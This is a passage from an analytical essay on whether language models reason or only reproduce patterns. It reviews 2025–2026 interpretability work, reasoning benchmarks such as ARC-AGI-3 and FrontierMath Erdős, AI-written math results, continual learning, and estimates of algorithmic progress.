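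These results are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of the underlying law, which is much of what David Deutsch says about machine learning. They are weaker evidence about whether a system is thinking, because a person can think about a problem without knowing the underlying law. Johannes Kepler, for example, was thinking when he described the orbits of the planets very accurately without Newton's law.

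*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains why the network had failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. The map of space it learned was too poor for it to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make it more robust to its own errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

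To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how much of the past the network could see. With a long record of a planet's positions, a network can fit a curve and continue it. With only the last two positions, it can't. If the time between observations is short, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 13. With no force acting on it, it would go on to 16. If it reaches only 15.5, the sun's pull must account for the missing 0.5. A network given only the 10 and the 13 has to compute that 0.5 from the planet's distance to the sun, so it has to learn something like a law of force. Liu and colleagues report that the network did learn this.

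A few simple changes fixed the failure, and none of them put the law of gravity into the network, so the failure wasn't a general limit of neural networks. But the researchers chose the restriction knowing that the right answer depended only on the recent past. Somebody looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose. They could try many, which automated researchers might do well, but they would still have to recognise the right answer.

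### Reasoning steps in language models

The Othello and planet networks were small and learned one subject each. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar structure in a large language model, Claude. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to get to Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer became Sacramento. They also found that the model sometimes chose a rhyme before it wrote the line that would end with it. These results show that a model can do more than react to the words it has just read, but they came from a fairly small number of examples.

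Gurnee and colleagues (2026) take a more systematic approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the team calculated how small changes to those numbers would affect the chance of the model outputting that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a pattern for each word. When the pattern for "spider" is strong in the model's activity, the model is ready to output "spider", even if it never does.

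The team could also swap one pattern for another. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appears inside it, and it answers 8. After the team swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. In another test, the model was going to end a line of verse with "the coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the answer that fit the new step 54% of the time in the smallest model and 70% in two larger ones.

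Perhaps the most informative experiment used a passage in Spanish. The team swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
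| Continue the passage | Writes fluent Spanish | Writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed the answers that required reasoning about the language, but the model could still write Spanish. The model seems to use one process for routine language and another for flexible reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare the flexible process to a global workspace, neuroscience's term for a shared store of information that many parts of the brain can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the distinction by contrasting a person's deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the brain activity that controls breathing.

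When the team suppressed the strongest patterns in this workspace, the model remained fluent and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell close to zero, and it became worse than a smaller model at analogies, translation and writing sonnets. The suppression harmed its maths much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

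Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. It invited several, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which anyone can download. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in this way, but expected the method to miss some concepts and detect others that aren't there.

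Nanda also considered whether the apparent reasoning could be a shortcut. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a vague sense of Frenchness with a general notion of capital cities and get Paris without representing France. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work at about the same stage. In Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate step typically worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests two steps. But on some of the prompts Nanda tried on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, so he couldn't rule out the shortcut there.

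### Structure and shortcuts together

People usually argue about whether language models really think or only reproduce patterns. The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say Anthropic's work points strongly away from the idea that models are "stochastic parrots" that can only regurgitate learned associations. That seems right, though a model with its workspace suppressed does somewhat resemble the parrot. It is fluent and knows a lot, but it is bad at combining facts. The ordinary model can do both kinds of processing, depending on the task.

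A model's account of which method it is using can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude adds two numbers, one part of the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. Dehaene and colleagues point out that people also invent explanations of their own mental processes. A reasonable-sounding account of a method is therefore poor evidence that the person or model used it.

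None of this shows that a model can form a really new concept, the ability Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks is missing. Spiders, ants and France were all in the training data. Gurnee and colleagues' method wouldn't help much in finding a new concept, because it mainly identifies concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and a new concept wouldn't have a word yet. The planet experiments come closer to testing this, but their network needed people to set up the problem in the right way.

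Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory, think the resemblance to the brain is real but list some large differences, including that a language model has no body and no lasting memory of what has happened to it. The lack of memory seems much more important for takeoff, because an automated researcher can do without a body, but one that can't remember why last month's experiment failed may repeat it.

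It matters little whether we call current systems intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question the *Nature* team set out to answer than to its argument, and points out that the team slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Some people take "AGI" to mean a system that could replace most workers, so the slip could make a claim about exam results sound like a forecast about the economy. Two people could agree that Claude can combine facts, plan a line of verse and write software, and that it lacks continual learning, but disagree about whether to call that thinking. They would still have no reason to expect different things from an AI company that used it.

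## Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

If AI only reproduces patterns, it should fail on problems unlike those in its training data. Researchers can test this even if people never agree on what counts as thinking. To find such problems, they have changed familiar puzzles, invented new games, and given AI mathematical questions that nobody had answered. AI now does well on many of these tests, but a good score doesn't always show that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

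### How a score can mislead

A model's training data may have included the test. Suppose that 60 of the 100 questions on a test appeared in the training data with their answers. A model that scores 70% may have remembered those 60 and solved only 10 of the other 40, in which case it can solve about 25% of new questions. The same problem can arise with questions that look unsolved. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

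A model can also get the right answer by a shortcut. Solving a word problem from a school textbook nearly always requires every number in it, so a model could score well by finding a way to use all the numbers, without following the story.

Finally, the software around the model, often called a harness, may solve part of the problem. If a harness includes a program for solving mazes, a good score on mazes shows little about the model's own ability. But removing all help isn't always fairer, since most people would do badly at long division without paper. For questions about takeoff, it usually makes sense to allow any help that an AI company could provide for real work, as long as nobody wrote it for the particular test.

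### Familiar problems with changes

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple examined whether models take shortcuts on a popular test of school arithmetic. They turned 100 of its problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse when only the numbers changed, though the score of GPT-4o, one of the strongest, hardly fell.

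Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. On problems like this, accuracy fell by about 65% for the weakest model and by about 17% even for o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering.

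A model that had only memorised answers would have got nearly all of the changed problems wrong, so memory alone can't explain these results. They fit better with models that had learned real methods along with some bad habits, such as using every number in the problem, which many schoolchildren also do.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), also from Apple, got far more attention. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. The models solved small stacks but failed completely on larger ones, and telling them the method didn't help.

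Critics soon found two faults in the experiment. In a reply written with Claude, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to list every move, and the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. At 10 tokens a move, a 15-disk puzzle would take about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one. The experiment also asked models to ferry pairs of people across a river. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but Apple's team still marked the models wrong for not finding a solution.

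These replies don't explain every failure. Listing the moves for 10 disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed at that too. This may reflect occasional slips more than a failure to understand the puzzle, since a model that got 99.9% of its moves right would finish all 1,023 only 36% of the time. The river crossing is better evidence for the sceptics, because pattern reproduction predicts more failures on puzzles the model has seen less often. One model could complete the 31 moves for a five-disk tower but failed a solvable river crossing that took only 11. Apple's team suggested that the web has few examples of river crossings of that size.

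But that model dates from early 2025, and newer ones can complete much longer chains of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has worked on a single proof for 16 hours, and a computer check found no invalid step in the result. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra could use software to catch its mistakes and the models Apple tested couldn't. Still, the 2025 failures are now poor evidence about what an agent can do.

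### Games without instructions

Developers can also train models on altered puzzles. This was a problem for François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which he built around his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. The first two versions used fixed sets of visual puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even carefully made sets can become vulnerable once training data targets them directly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, therefore switched to games. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it described plans for hundreds of never-before-seen environments that would be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

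The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no instructions. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The games rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so facts from the internet are of little use. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a program that tries everything will do badly even if it eventually wins.

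When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, took the poor results of language models on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps" in their ability to explore and adapt. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on another.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons:

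| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement, rather than with the 99.9% that people widely used.

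The 99.9% is still good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, because ARC Prize says the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't supply the rules of the games. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also play badly. The lower score is good evidence that Astra is much worse at choosing what to write down, which would matter in an automated researcher.

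ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, using the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. However, the comparison doesn't measure computation, and Astra may do an enormous amount of it between actions.

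In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game and their rules, and used it to write plans such as extending one arm, retracting another and then shortening the first. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find a route through a maze with guards. It later added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This is rather like the process of guessing and criticising that David Deutsch thinks machine learning leaves out, though in a very small world.

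OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar games, since anyone can play some of ARC Prize's games online. Astra would then have known the kind of game in advance, though not the rules of each test game, and the result would be less impressive. But Astra would still be learning new rules in fewer moves than most people, which nobody expected from pattern reproduction. The narrowness of the games is a bigger limitation. ARC Prize says that their rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

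### Sixty-eight open problems

An open mathematical problem is new in a stronger sense, because there is no published solution for a model to learn. AI companies announced solutions to several open problems in 2026, but usually without saying how many attempts had failed, what the attempts had cost, or how much mathematicians had helped. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, aims to measure how well models solve open problems under fixed conditions.

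Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and an offline library of 476,000 papers to search, but no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

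Using Lean removes any doubt about whether a proof is valid, but it makes the test harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used a deep theorem nobody had written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument but score nothing because it failed to write the argument in Lean.

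Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Since 68 attempts at $300 come to about $20,000, each solution cost about $10,000. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total. Its 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed.

One of the five was Erdős's first serious problem, which dates from 1931, when he was 18. Choose some whole numbers so that no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which keep the largest number down to 7. With n numbers, doubling each time makes the largest equal to 0.5 × 2^n. Mathematicians had got the 0.5 down to about 0.22, and Erdős conjectured that it couldn't go all the way down towards zero. Astra proved that it can. (This solution went over the $300 budget, so it didn't count towards the score.)

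These results are hard to explain as recall. Astra proved another of the problems in all four of its attempts, using what Adamczewski and Bloom think are three distinct arguments. A model repeating a stored proof would be unlikely to do that. But they warn that a new proof may not contain a significant new idea. Even a famous problem can stay unsolved because everyone happened to miss a small change to a known method.

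*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release by OpenAI that month. A quarter of the problems, which were chosen for their difficulty, were therefore solved in less than three months. This is not equivalent to a score of 25% on the test, because the attempts had no common budget and Epoch counts solutions from anyone.

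### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release on 6 October 2026. It consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in many areas of mathematics, written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. 372 is about 9% of that, but this isn't really a success rate, because some manuscripts claim only partial progress and OpenAI chose which results were worth publishing.

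Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

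Even if every result without a Lean proof were wrong, the remaining results would contain far more new mathematics than a system could produce by repeating published work. However, Lean only guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so someone still has to check that this is the statement the manuscript claims to prove. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the paper. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

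Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem behind this result, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, a model can have help with an open problem even when nobody has published a solution. OpenAI also says that nearly all of the October papers came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland recommends treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. The fixed-budget test is much smaller, but it doesn't have these problems, so it is better evidence of what AI can do unaided.

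On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One of them, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is the most useful for judging whether a model is reproducing patterns. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find out whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy many small conditions at once. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Hundreds of papers rely on it. A model that reproduced what computer scientists had written would presumably have produced the answer that the hypothesis was probably true.

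Anthropic also announced a disproof, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's Lean code proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. The two researchers who first stated the hypothesis are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported in early November that the result was still awaiting that verdict. The disproof contradicted most of what the models had read, though not every expert, since Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years.

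The other two results are less informative for now. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around, in any number of dimensions. The other is a 1,147-page proof of part of a famous problem in quantum physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is keeping that proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so it can't yet count as evidence.

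### Solving problems and forming concepts

One reply to all of these results comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who regards new concepts, not new proofs, as the strong sign of general intelligence. He took this position before most of the results appeared, so he didn't invent it to explain them away. His example of a new concept is angular momentum, which gave physicists something new to reason with, in contrast to a category like "red and smaller than a microwave", which anyone can assemble from parts. He would be alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from AI and building further theory on them.

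Adamczewski and Bloom accept part of this. Their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work it is often much harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements than to prove them. But Litt's observation also counts against Benson-Tilsen, because solving a hard enough problem already involves some of the work he thinks is missing. Astra received only the final conjecture, so it had to discover any intermediate statements itself.

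This distinction is hard to make for two of Astra's solutions. In one, it disproved Erdős's first conjecture by constructing a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He may therefore have supplied a better concept than the one the model used in its proof.

The other solution looks more like the product of a new idea. According to a conjecture from 1962, any network with enough links must contain every tree of a given size, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Astra's proof lists the points of the network in every possible order and counts the links from the first point in each list to later ones. It then compares this total with the most there could be if some tree were missing. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. The difficulty was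 in finding the right thing to count, and people had been trying to prove the conjecture for over sixty years. A sceptic can still call this recombination, because mathematicians often prove things by counting something in two ways.

Benson-Tilsen would probably ask, reasonably, whether anyone uses the idea for anything else. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an AI disproof from May 2026, about distances between points, has already inspired further developments. This is the right sort of evidence, but it comes from the company that produced the disproof, and mathematicians can build on a result without getting a new concept from it.

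Some people also suspect that the unreleased model chose some of its own problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems in the October release, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did choose good problems itself, that would be better evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view than most of the proofs are.

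Nothing clearly meets his standard yet, but it is too early to expect it to, because mathematicians can take years to adopt a concept and have barely begun to read these papers. Some of the papers are very hard to read. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician who wrote the account in Information Age, found one so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out if it had come to him as a journal editor.

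A fair test would be to list the new definitions in the October manuscripts, make a similar list from human papers of the same month in the same fields, and count how many definitions from each list other mathematicians were using three years later. If the AI definitions did about as well, that would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's position. He expects that models may form a few concepts in a limited way, and suspects that even interesting concepts might sometimes not need much general intelligence. The first is a reasonable hedge, but the second could protect his view from almost any result unless he says beforehand which concepts would count as evidence against it. The clearest standard he has given is new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, produced at about the same rate, in a field that needs them.

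### Which predictions have failed

The strong form of the pattern-reproduction view has failed. It implied that language models would do badly when the rules were new, and that they couldn't prove anything important that people hadn't already proved. As late as 2025, a sceptic could name an unfamiliar video game as a task a model was sure to fail. Astra now learns such games in fewer moves than most people, and it has settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Six months after the survey described "fundamental gaps" in exploration, those gaps looked much less fundamental.

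Sceptics can still point out that these successes all came on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Each game has a definite way to win, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. This fits Richard Meadows's prediction that AI would be superb at such tasks. The agents that failed to produce an acceptable AI research paper had no such check. None of these tests shows that a model can keep learning from month to month, either, and Astra's trouble with its own notes suggests that better reasoning won't automatically bring that ability.

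A sceptic can also keep a broader version of the pattern-reproduction view by arguing that every proof combines known steps, so Astra only recombined patterns in a very complicated way. But the same is true of nearly every human proof, and if recombining patterns lets a machine do anything a mathematician does, the view gives no reason to think that takeoff is far off. To make it useful again, sceptics would have to name a kind of problem that the next models will fail to solve. The best candidate seems to be open-ended innovation, where nobody sets the goal in advance, which ARC Prize is considering how to test.

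## Whether current systems lead continuously to general cognition

Systems that learn unfamiliar games in a few moves and prove conjectures that had defeated mathematicians have some of what general cognition requires, but current machine learning might not achieve the rest. The sceptics' third premise is that current machine learning isn't a step toward general cognition at all. Whether that's true depends on what counts as a step. The strongest claim on the other side is that more computing power, data and reinforcement learning will be enough. People who don't believe that may still think that current systems will be part of the eventual system, help researchers find it, or fund the search.

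### Learning that lasts

People who doubt that extending current methods will lead to general cognition often point to continual learning, which current systems lack because developers freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Developers could keep training the model while people use it, but new learning tends to destroy old learning. A toy model with two weights shows why. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so for inputs of 1 and 1 it correctly gives 2. Suppose it must now learn to give 3 for inputs of 1 and 0. Training on that example alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, because the second weight multiplies a zero and so doesn't affect the output. The model now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old inputs. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training will find them only if it includes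 the old example again.

Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that it is just as inevitable in large language models. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes slowly. An AI company can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, but that is closer to another training run than to learning on the job.

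Developers also have practical reasons to freeze a model. Safety tests are much less informative if the model changes afterward, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that each business customer would need its own copy of a model that kept learning, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one, which happens every few months. On this view, the obstacle to letting models keep learning is more economic than technical, and developers might remove it fairly quickly if they ran out of other improvements.

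People who build these systems disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That prediction looks too optimistic, since Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a commentary from the second half of 2026, still describes agents as struggling to absorb new knowledge from their work.

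Much of the research on continual learning avoids changing the model's weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats the problem as one of managing context, which means choosing what text the model sees. An agent writes notes, and its software returns them when they seem relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models use their notes better. It reports that Claude could ignore an irrelevant note about an apple, while another model, Kimi K2.5, always mentioned it. But the Pathways commentary criticizes Claude for doing this too, for instance by mentioning a user's job search at the end of an answer about fruit flies.

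A test called Continual-ARC measures whether an agent's notes save it any effort. The agent gets a stream of small grid puzzles, and each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the old answer no longer works. Wrong answers and demonstrations use up a budget. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the test, reports that three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing with the notes they chose to keep. One retrieved its notes nearly every time, but they contained only general advice. Another never created its store of notes in 600 sessions.

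When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save. The models could therefore use a good record but didn't work out what to record, which fits Astra's trouble with its notes in the ARC games. Training might fix that without a new kind of AI. But the researchers had to tell the agents what form of record suited these puzzles, and in most jobs nobody knows that in advance.

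Steven Byrnes doubts that notes can ever be enough. In a discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he treats a model with fixed weights as choosing among the hypotheses that its training has made available. More context helps it choose, but in the cases that concern him, he thinks the right hypothesis is so far outside the set that no amount of context would help. This is a good argument if the set is small. But nobody knows how large the set is for a model that can write programs. A program can express any hypothesis that a computer can represent, though the model would still have to find the right one.

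Byrnes accepts that software could collect a model's experiences and regularly retrain it on them. If that worked, he says, the continual learning would come from the retraining software, not from imitation. He may be right, but the source wouldn't matter to an AI company. He also believes nobody can turn the training that follows pretraining into a real continual learning algorithm, though he leaves that belief outside the scope of his argument.

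Other researchers want to change how networks learn. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But the source is a venture capital firm's interview with two founders, and a large model that learned for a year without forgetting would be much better evidence.

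### Learning from few examples

A model that could learn on the job would still be a poor employee if it needed thousands of examples of everything. One Astral Codex Ten reader imagined an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. Its manager would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 to 10, which few managers would be willing to do.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains why AI companies think they can accept their models' inefficient learning in training. He estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as people during training, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. For the user, learning within a conversation is what matters, and that has improved with more reinforcement learning. As evidence, Astra needed fewer moves than most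 people to learn the ARC games. With a long enough context, a model might be able to refer back to its first six months at work and never need to change its weights.

That would take a lot of context. Chan and colleagues use a rough figure of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, so 125 working days would come to more than 60 million. The model would also have to identify which of those tokens mattered.

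Patel's own doubt is about how AI systems can practise some tasks. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, but he thinks the tasks also have to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts at once in identical conditions. A thousand agents can each get a copy of the same unfinished program and try to complete it. They can't all practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. A developer can build imitations of popular websites, but this takes a lot of human work. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and apps than to write code, even though success is easy to check in both cases.

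Running a company for ten years is about as far from grindable as a task can be. If extending current methods works mainly through practice, we should expect very strong abilities in some areas and weak ones in others. The Pathways commentary describes something like this. Developers have worked hard to make reinforcement learning generalise beyond easily checked tasks, without large gains so far, and models that can solve open problems still show worse judgement than an intern in parts of software engineering. Skill at grindable tasks alone would not amount to general cognition, but it might be enough to automate much of AI research, because a company can run a thousand copies of many small experiments.

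### Where the gains have come from

The history of AI progress also bears on how far current methods will go. If better algorithms have arrived steadily, they may continue to, but if most progress has come from larger computers, it should slow when companies can't afford to keep expanding them.

An earlier study estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, changed one improvement at a time back to an older method, and measured how much more computing the network needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs (an older type of network) with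 transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped, and their combined gain was only a factor of 7.9.

The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as in the evidence that Forethought discusses. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The transformer contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between network size and the amount of data contributed 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes multiply to about 1,300-fold, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else the researchers counted.

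This is a long extrapolation, because the largest network tested had 29 million parameters. It also covers only pretraining, up to 2023. But if it is roughly right, the steady improvement in algorithms came mostly from one 2017 invention, the transformer, whose advantage grew as companies built larger computers.

Byrnes accepts this account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, and explains it with an example. Suppose the transformer was 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone who measured progress against the LSTM would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the transformer.

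He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have increased training efficiency by a factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year. He puts other progress, such as better data, longer context, and code that makes fuller use of the chips, in separate categories. Some of these matter a lot, but he thinks the gains from fuller chip use can't keep compounding, since a company can't use more than 100% of a chip.

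As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a factor of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests this could be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to show his account can fit the total, so they aren't separate evidence for it. He also says he has no experience training language models.

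Genewein and colleagues believe almost the opposite, that many small changes account for most of the gains. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and estimate that effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year. The disagreement would matter if investment stopped growing. On their figures, effective computing power would still grow 4.5-fold a year. With Byrnes's 30% for algorithms, it would only about double each year, so a tenfold increase would take around three and a half years instead of one and a half.

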